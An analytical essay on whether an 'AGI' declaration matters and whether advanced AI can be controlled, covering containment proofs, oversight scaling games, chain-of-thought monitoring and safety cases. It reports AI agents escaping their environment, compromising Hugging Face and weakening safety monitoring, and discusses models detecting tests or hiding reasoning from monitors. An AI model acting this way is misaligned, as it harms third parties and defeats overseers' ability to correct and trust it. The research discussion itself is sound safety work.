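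Altman had used much the same words. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. The article is dated 7 September, but Siegler's column linked to the interview on launch day, so Altman was not backing away from Brockman's claim after a bad reception. Days before the launch, Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) had reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he could call AGI by the end of the year. Within about a week of that report, Brockman thought AGI had probably arrived.

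Outside experts mostly disagreed with Brockman. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim by. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived, but Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

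Customers got a more capable product that day. Astra operates browsers, spreadsheets and other software through the same screen a person would use. According to OpenAI figures reported by Franzen, it completed 72.6% of a set of computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes on each, while the company's previous model completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Earlier models also played a major part in supervising Astra's training, which was a first for OpenAI.

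The words "AGI era" changed almost nothing. Microsoft kept its licence and OpenAI kept making its payments. OpenAI's charter promised that it would stop competing if another suitable project came close to AGI first, so a claim about its own model did not trigger the promise. No government rule depended on the word. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that US review before release was voluntary and that Europe had no pre-release check. If Brockman had made the same remark in early April, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether it was a declaration under the contract, and he might have phrased it more carefully.

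### The argument that a declaration calls for no action

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued well before Astra, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), that a claim of this kind should not matter. They expect AGI to lack two properties that made the atomic bomb a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project. The visible explosion left no doubt that the bomb had worked, and the bomb had an immediate effect, since its use contributed to a quick end to the Second World War.

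Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is diffusion, the process by which people take up a technology. Before an AI system changes an industry, someone has to build useful products around it, workers have to learn to use them, companies have to reorganise, and lawmakers have to adapt the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%. The growth was remarkable because it lasted so long. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, with people moving to tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

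This also explains why they think nobody can recognise AGI on the day of its release. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the system can reveal that. If AGI is defined by economic work, people could therefore identify it only in retrospect. Brockman's guess about how people will look back at Astra fits this view rather well, although he was making a case for the milestone.

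Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to catastrophic risk. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, while *power* is its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system, so greater capability does not by itself take control away from them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have strong business reasons to keep adequate oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

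The quiet after the Astra announcement is only weak evidence for their view. OpenAI and Microsoft had already removed the one important consequence that a declaration could have triggered, and a few months provide little evidence about a forecast that covers decades.

The diffusion argument works well for hospitals and schools, where thousands of organisations have to change what they do, but less well when an AI system's output is enough to produce the effect. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists recent achievements of AI systems that include constructing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and finding nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let a local user gain extra privileges. A correct proof settles its question at once, and an attacker who has found such a flaw doesn't have to wait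 for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

The distinction between capability and power seems right, but it is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. OpenAI advertised Astra mainly for its ability to take actions on a user's computer, and an OpenAI researcher said she expected people to delegate much more complex work while directing it "at a much higher level". People do choose how much power to hand over, but many are currently handing over more with each release, and the developer earns money when they do.

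None of this justifies declaring that AGI has arrived. If a model can find dangerous software flaws, the people who maintain the software should act on that, and knowing that the model's developer calls it AGI doesn't help them.

### Why automated AI research may be different

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about one threshold, recursive self-improvement. If AI systems could improve themselves without running into limits, the effects might include sudden jumps, even if adoption stayed slow. They recommend early warning systems for this, but add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, since AGI could arrive long before or after recursive self-improvement.

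Gradual automation of AI research could produce a sharp change in its pace. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, but once the last 1% is automated, human labour no longer limits it at all.

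AI researchers would still be limited by experiments, which need chips and time, and by data that comes only from the real world. If running experiments takes up a tenth of the original research time and AI cannot shorten it, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI researchers are. Narayanan and Kapoor put a lot of weight on such bottlenecks, including researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the remaining limits slow research. This is a practical question because AI already does part of this research, and a company that tracks its own research could measure some of the limits.

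Genewein and colleagues treat automated research as a possible accelerator and discuss hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, rather than the same time as in exponential growth. If the first doubling took a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, an unlimited number would fit into two years. Real systems run into limits long before that, and Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. But nobody knows when those limits would take effect for AI research. Their modest recommendation is to keep measuring how far AI has automated the work.

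### A series of changes instead of one

*From AGI to ASI*, co-written by Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", gives AGI no special status as an end point. The report uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and an ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time.

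Both are regions on a continuum. The report bases this on the Legg–Hutter score, which defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler ones. The score has no natural break at the human level. Its maximum is reached by a theoretical agent called AIXI, which engineers can approximate but no computer can run exactly. On this account, the only true end point is unreachable, and any threshold before it is somebody's choice.

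Genewein and colleagues suggest that the future may look more like a series of transformative changes than a single step when AGI arrives. They also allow that AGI could turn out to be a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

Falling costs are one reason to expect a series of arrivals. The report estimates that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. It multiplies yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar (1.5 times), hardware spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get about 11, then rounds down. Even without more spending, it estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The report acknowledges that these rates might not last. If they do, the same ability could have one set of effects when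 only a government can afford it and another when almost anyone can. A declaration that marks the ability's first appearance would miss most of these effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree with Genewein and colleagues that AGI is probably the wrong event to wait for, but disagree about how fast change will come. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have decades to adapt. Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue to accelerate, in which case several changes could come close together.

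### Choosing what to attach to the line

When declaring AGI has consequences, people have a reason to fight over where the threshold is. OpenAI would have gained from a declaration and Microsoft would have lost, so neither could judge neutrally, and they bargained over every improvement to the procedure. Removing the consequences ended the fight and left Brockman free to announce the AGI era without anyone having to accept or contest it.

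For commercial terms, the dates that replaced the clause are probably better than any definition of AGI, since both companies can plan around 2030. But a date is a bad trigger for safeguards, because a dangerous ability may appear before or after it. Safeguards need a trigger that depends on what AI can do. A specific one, such as the share of AI research done without people, at least gives the parties something to measure.

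They would still argue about the measurement, and which way a developer argued would depend on what the declaration triggers. Under the clause, OpenAI had a reason to declare too early. If a rule instead required a developer to stop training new models once AI did 90% of its research, the developer would have a reason to report 85%. An expert panel like the one from October 2025 could not prevent this, because it could act only after the developer made a declaration. For a safety trigger, assessors need access to the evidence and the power to start an assessment themselves.

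It also helps to start with small consequences. If the first trigger is an outside audit when AI does half of the research, a company that thinks the measurement is unfair loses some staff time and has little reason to fight hard. Heavier duties can follow at higher levels, when there is more evidence. Adding duties in stages suits a continuum better than making them all depend on the word "AGI", although the heaviest duties will attract disputes wherever they begin.

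The last weakness of the clause was that the two companies had every right to delete it, since it was their contract. The clause was supposed to protect the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but nobody else had a vote when that protection became inconvenient. A trigger meant to protect outsiders will last only if someone other than the parties must agree to its removal.

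## Judging whether a system can be controlled

A developer can use a trigger based on capability to identify when control starts to matter, but someone still has to judge whether people have control of the system. The best evidence would be a proof that the system cannot do serious harm. Some computer scientists argue that such a proof is mathematically impossible for a superintelligence.

### The halting argument

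*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical procedure called Harm, which always determines correctly and in finite time whether running any program *R* on any input *D* would harm people. If Harm existed, control would be easy, because a computer could run only the programs that Harm cleared.

They prove that Harm cannot exist because it would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this for every program. The proof goes as follows:

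1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something that harms people.
3. *T* cannot hurt anyone while it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if *T* stops, and causes none if *T* runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether *T* stops.
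5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. They also think, based on Rice's theorem, that we may not know when superintelligence has arrived. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

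*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the original paper's proof is correct but concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, which nobody needs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is harmless. An assessor has to judge one particular system, and its developer can design that system to be easier to check.

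A checker can also err on the side of caution by approving only the programs it can prove harmless and blocking all others. It will never let a harmful program through, which is consistent with the halting argument, but it will block some harmless ones. Computability theory does not establish whether a system useful enough to count as AGI could ever pass such a checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, programs that write the most symbols possible for their size before they stop. No procedure can identify them at every size, and when their paper came out, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case. People can sometimes answer an undecidable question one size at a time, although the effort grows without limit.

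### Proofs about particular programs

Proofs about particular programs have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, so most projects did without them. Alfonseca and colleagues' 2021 description of formal verification as available only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, is now out of date.

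EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the new proofs cover 239 test programs, given inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally without crashing or misusing memory. Programmers can state that property exactly, but nobody knows how to do the same for "does not harm people", because whether an output is harmful depends on what happens in the world afterwards.

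In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system and conclude that developers should build systems from proven parts. They point out that an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If the input has *L* bits, an assessor could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs. This is impossible in practice, because a 40-character message takes about 320 bits, and 2^320 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

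Melo and colleagues propose a filter in which a judge function examines each output and either passes it on or replaces it with one the judge is known to accept. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network inside it does. This works well for simple rules, such as requiring a probability to lie between 0 and 1. For an agent that runs a business, the judge would have to predict the consequences of each action. The method therefore shifts the unsolved problem of control to defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues admit is the main difficulty.

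### Yampolskiy's broader claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than the halting argument. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he draws on limits from many fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He also puts the burden of proof on developers, because computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable, even in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Yampolskiy concluded that people should never let an AI out of confinement.

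*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a more recent version of the claim, arguing from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and that powerful models will therefore be unpredictable.

People can know the limits of what a system can do without being able to predict its behavior. For example, a computer might be able to run any program but be connected only to a ten-watt lamp. No general procedure can predict whether a given program will ever light the lamp, but the lamp will never use more than ten watts, because the wiring sets that limit for every program. A developer can limit an AI system in the same way by restricting what it is connected to.

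People want AGI to do far more than simple tasks such as switching on a lamp. A system that advises governments or writes software has wide and varied effects, and each restriction makes it less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the most secure confinement could make the AI useless.

Alfonseca has also extended the claim from superintelligence to AGI. Yuan (2021) reports his argument that AGI would be equivalent to human beings, and that we can ask whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. Clearly not, but the delivery company manages without full control of its drivers because it can notice failures and respond. The comparison is more reassuring about AGI than about superintelligence, because people might be unable to notice a superintelligence's failures or respond to them.

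Yampolskiy is probably right that *full* control is impossible, but the same is true of aircraft and hospitals. His point about the burden of proof is more important, because showing that an impossibility argument fails is not evidence that anyone can control a given system. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. It is more useful to ask how often control would fail, which researchers can begin to measure.

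### How oversight fails as the gap grows

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let a weaker overseer, human or AI, supervise a more capable system. Some early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult tasks and an AI assistant that made mistakes but had not been told to deceive them. People who used the assistant did much better than the assistant alone or people without help.

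Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied systems that try to defeat their overseers. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini". Each model received one score for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

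Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

The paper's main relation is between skill in a game and general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In their account, the relation has three stages. Below some level of ability, a model plays badly, and small improvements in ability don't help. Above that level, skill rises linearly with ability until the model plays about as well as anyone can, after which more ability makes no difference.

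They tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from zero, adding one to four each time, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who always stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win, so a model that plays this way cannot get any better at the game. The results roughly followed the three stages.

The next four games resemble oversight more closely. Their success rates are calculated for a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer. With a gap that large, users would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

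| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 9.4% |

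The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the judge's skill adds almost nothing. In the other games, a Guard that acted at random would almost never win. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

In three of the four games, Guards gained more from greater ability than Houdinis did. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing working programs that contained faults, but no better at hiding the faults. An overseer about as capable as the system it watches might therefore do reasonably well. Overseeing AGI or superintelligence is harder because, at some point, people or weaker systems have to supervise something more capable than themselves.

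### Chains of overseers

One possible solution is to use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that model to oversee the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole process works is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Whether splitting oversight into steps helps depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer. If a Guard is 400 points better than an equally capable Houdini, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and four equal steps succeed about 33% of the time. If the Guard has no such advantage and the gap is 400 points, a single step still succeeds 9% of the time, but two equal steps succeed only 6% of the time, because the smaller gap at each step doesn't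 make up for the added chance of failure. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps, so a longer chain wouldn't improve them.

Engels and colleagues point out several limits. The models played a deceptive role because a prompt told them to, and a system that became deceptive through training might behave differently. The researchers simulated only single steps and calculated the rates for chains by treating the steps as independent, but a mistake in one step could carry over to the next. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. I would not use 13.5% or 9.4% as a forecast for any real system. The work is most useful as a method that other researchers could apply to the safeguards developers actually use.

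The paper also explains why a single success rate is not enough. If oversight is tested at regular intervals and fails each test with probability *q*, the probability that people still have control after *n* tests is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Engels and colleagues call the time this probability takes to fall to one half the "control half-life". With one test a year, a 10% chance of failure gives a half-life of under seven years, and a 1% chance gives 69 years.

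For comparison, the US requires the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 per year. The same yearly chance of losing control would give a half-life of about 6,900 years. The formula assumes that the chance of failure never changes and that no one can recover from a failure, so it would overstate the risk if oversight improved over time. But it shows that a developer needs a far lower failure rate for a system that will run for decades than for a short experiment.

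### Goal alignment and value alignment

Weak oversight is less dangerous if a system would behave well without it. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist published an essay about how far the company had got with this. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, distinguishes two kinds of alignment:

- **Goal alignment** is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal that someone has set for it. It includes following the right instructions when several people give them.
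- **Value alignment** is whether an AI holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its goals are unclear or conflict, or when it faces an unfamiliar or hostile situation.

For example, a company might ask an agent to reduce its computing costs. A goal-aligned agent will work hard to do so. If the quickest way is to delete records that another team needs, and nobody has mentioned those records, the agent needs a reason beyond the goal to leave them alone. Pachocki admits that the boundary between goal alignment and value alignment is blurry, since an agent that really cared about the goal would try to infer what the company wanted. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

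Value alignment is difficult because a model that behaves well throughout training may not generalise the same values to new situations. Developers can train a model on only a limited range of situations, and more capable models work with more abstract ideas in settings that differ more from their training, which now include many other AI systems. Pachocki adds that future systems must keep human values whether or not they think people are supervising them. He says nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

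The two main training methods have different weaknesses. In the first, developers reward a model when its actions fit a written set of principles, usually with another AI doing the grading. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the grading did not cover. In the second, developers train the model on data that encourages good behaviour, or steer it towards the better-behaved parts of what it has already learned. These good habits may not survive further training on very hard tasks, because the model can learn to use well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another developer's model.

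Some pessimists draw a stronger conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that current training produces a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn rewards, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes this argument and questions whether alien motivations have to be unsafe. The argument does seem to have a gap, because a system could have many strange interests and still reliably accept correction and refuse to hurt people. It would need to generalise well on those points rather than share all human values, though nobody has shown that current methods achieve even this.

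Pachocki also writes that Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits advances that OpenAI had worked on for a long time. The essay gives no figures for this comparison, which comes from the company that sells both models. He warns that alignment may not improve faster than general intelligence, so a better-aligned model could still be more dangerous if it is also much more capable.

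### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's main method of checking alignment is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. If developers reward only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI tried to keep it that way from its first public reasoning model onwards. It hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable.

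Pachocki now finds the method progressively less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing out their reasoning at all, so the text reveals less of what they are capable of.

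He hopes OpenAI can recover some of the lost reliability, for instance by training monitors that also examine activity inside the network. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that borrows Pachocki's title, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Astra's lack of monitorability alarming.

Pachocki's findings about Astra are therefore harder to interpret together than separately. OpenAI still relies on chain-of-thought monitoring to study Astra, so part of its evidence about the model's alignment comes from a method that is becoming less trustworthy. The reported improvement may still be real, but a developer also needs to be able to check good behaviour, and OpenAI is losing some of its ability to do so.

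### Incidents at OpenAI

Failures have already happened outside the laboratory. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment they were supposed to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its development of new models.

Pachocki notes that the agents respected one boundary by not trying to manipulate people. But they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of values they had learned elsewhere. Because those values generalised unevenly, a test that covered only manipulation would have given the agents a good result.

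The company has published other cases. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the total had reached 19. Later that month, ABC News reported that some agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

These cases show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but they don't give a failure rate. To calculate one, an assessor would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out, how many failures OpenAI missed and how it chose which to publish. A company that looks harder for problems may find more of them, so the number of reported incidents is a poor way to compare developers. The incidents are also some evidence of control, since people found out what had happened and OpenAI could still pause its work.

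### What experts expect

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added, as Curi and colleagues report, that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic because he believed it and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly.

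Hubinger also considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. This is consistent with his estimate, which depends mostly on systems that do not exist yet. Evidence that today's models are safe would do little to lower his estimate unless it also showed that the methods would work on much more capable successors.

Other experts hold very different views. According to Engels and colleagues, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers the probability that people would lose control of superintelligence negligible, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at roughly 10% to 20%. They place Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, among those who regard loss of control as the default outcome. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, gives no number but says a genuine loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act".

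Hubinger's estimate is for human extinction by a certain date, while the figures that Engels and colleagues collect are for loss of control if someone builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, for example, could consistently give a low estimate for the first and a high one for the second.

Even so, the disagreement is large enough to change decisions. In the earlier example, where the harm is nine times the benefit, the chance of losing control has to be below 10%. LeCun's estimate is well below that threshold but Amodei's is not, and no experiment has yet shown which is more accurate. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years averages about 1% a year, a hundred times the US limit on the annual chance of damage to a reactor core.

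People inside the companies know their systems best, but they have interests of their own, since warnings can make a product sound powerful and reassurance helps to sell it. Coxon's warning deserves some extra weight because he gave up a job over it, although that is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right.

### Why tests before arrival leave doubt

A developer can test earlier models and, before release, test the new system in a restricted setting. Both tests are worth doing, but a bad result is much more informative than a good one. For example, a system that breaks out of a simple test environment is clearly not ready for wider use.

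Whether a system can be controlled depends partly on how much power it has. A system that is unable to take control may behave well simply because it has no opportunity to do otherwise. Once a successor is able to take control, its developer needs to know how it will use that ability, but nobody has observed it in that position. The developer cannot safely find out by giving it a real opportunity to take over.

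A capable system may also detect tests. Melo and colleagues note that a large model could in theory pursue the intended objective during training and switch to a different one after deployment. Chin and colleagues mention that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitors among the abilities that could contribute to loss of control. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves otherwise.

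Rare failures are hard to detect even in an honest system. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. For one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. Software can run that many trials, but the result applies only if they resemble the situations the system will face in use. Those situations change after release as people connect the system to new tools, rely on it more and surround it with other AI systems.

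Some researchers are working on safeguards that operate while a system is in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method with formal guarantees for overseeing deployed agents. It draws on conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a safety margin that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble past ones, so they would be weakest when a much more capable system first appeared.

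### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Pachocki wants developers to build up safety cases for more capable AI step by step, and to let confidence in safety limit how fast they scale their systems. For control, a convincing case would have to do at least the following:

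- State what counts as losing control, who would lose it, and how high a chance of this is acceptable over what period.
- Describe the exact system, including its tools, its permissions and the other systems it can reach.
- Show that the system could not cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try.
- Support each safeguard with evidence from attempts to defeat it, and explain why the result should hold for a system more capable than any tested so far.
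- Say what would invalidate the argument, and who would then restrict or stop the system.

A developer running a software-writing agent on an isolated computer might prove that part of the isolating software cannot misuse memory, as Claude did for the open-source libraries. The developer might then measure how often each of two monitors misses a forbidden action. If each misses one in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. But if both read the same chain of thought and the model stops writing its plans there, they will fail together. The developer therefore needs evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons, which is often harder to get than evidence that each one works.

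A safety case also has to expire when the system or its access changes. The argument for this agent would no longer hold if the developer gave the agent internet access or replaced its model with a stronger one, and someone would have to make the case again.

The simplest argument for weak systems is that they are unable to do the harm. That argument gets weaker as a developer approaches AGI and is almost useless for superintelligence, so the case has to depend more on safeguards and alignment. Overseers did badly in those areas against much stronger models in the games, and Pachocki thinks no laboratory has done enough in them to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

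## Choosing between AGI and other goals

If nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for AGI, a developer or government needs good reasons to pursue it instead of something easier to control. Several such reasons exist, and critics of AGI sometimes give them too little attention.

### The case for aiming at AGI

One general system can serve many ends, including some that its developers never considered. Claude, for example, drafts emails and essays and has proved security properties in 123 software libraries. A general system can also save a lot of money compared with building a specialised tool for each use. If the general system costs $10 billion to develop and each specialised tool costs $50 million, the general system is cheaper once it replaces more than 200 tools, and each further use costs little to add.

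Generality may also be what makes a system useful. A system that helps to develop a drug has to read chemistry papers, write software to analyse trials and anticipate what regulators will ask. It may also have to identify relevant results from unrelated fields, and nobody can list those fields in advance. If most valuable work is like this, a developer who gives up generality also gives up most of the benefits.

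A shared aim also helps organise research and money. Investors can back "AGI" without knowing which method will work, and researchers in different specialities can treat their projects as parts of one effort. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, helped announce the Stargate data-centre project at the White House and told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. AGI was a good way to promote the investment, but according to *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), Son then added that "after that, that's not the goal", because artificial superintelligence would come next.

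Some supporters say AGI inspires ambitious science. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) replies that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems. That is true, but the people who fund AGI might not spend the same money on, say, public health.

### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) say they think having AGI as a shared goal does more harm than good. They describe six traps that prevent researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

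In the *illusion of consensus*, people use the same term and assume they have the same goal. Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They began by describing AGI as something that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, but better. They ended by describing it as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio thinks would also describe an automated telephone switchboard.

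*Supercharging bad science* happens when a goal is so vague that almost any result counts as progress towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite researchers who treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether it matched human imagination. Salvaggio compares this to building a bridge that bears weight, which shows that the engineering works but does not confirm a theory that bridges understand gravity.

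Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. One of the paper's examples is universal intelligence, the idea behind the Legg–Hutter score. People can use this idea without saying which tasks are worth doing.

In a *goal lottery*, luck or money determines the goal. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be wrong, and it took off in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar problem in OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and in the competition for top benchmark scores. Researchers gain prestige from a high score even if the benchmark is a poor measure of how well a model works in practice.

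A developer who expects to build a system that can do anything may put off deciding what it is for. This is called *generality debt*, after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. Salvaggio gives the example of people using more energy now in the hope that AGI will tell us how to solve the climate crisis.

*Normalised exclusion* means leaving out the people and disciplines that should help choose the goal. Labour unions, for instance, have had little say in AGI, although most of its developers want it to transform work. The cost of computing power also excludes most universities.

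If people could control any AGI system, correcting and stopping it as needed, generality debt would become less serious, because they could safely ask the system for help with the decisions they had put off. Some of the bad science would probably be gone too, because demonstrating control requires precise claims and careful tests. The other four traps would remain almost unchanged, except that two might get worse, because an obedient system carries out its operator's values, and it would matter more whose values those were and who had been left out.

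The traps are mostly a separate problem from control. A government could accept all of these criticisms, drop the word "AGI", and still end up with systems that nobody can control.

The weakest part of the paper is the claim that AGI makes the traps worse. Blili-Hamelin admits in Hendrix's interview that all of the bad-science problems exist independently of AGI, and the paper supports the claim with examples but no comparison. Blili-Hamelin and the coauthors also can't rule out that a better account of AGI, such as the Levels of AGI framework, would avoid the traps. They reply that AGI appeals to people as a goal because it unifies the field, whereas they want researchers to pursue many specific goals. This is a good argument for a whole field, which can spread its money and computing power across many projects, but it is less helpful to a single company that has to choose one.

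If researchers insist on an overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is worthwhile, but it is even harder to tell when it has been achieved than when AGI has.

### What AI researchers said they preferred

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 77% of respondents gave priority to "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) quote these figures in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

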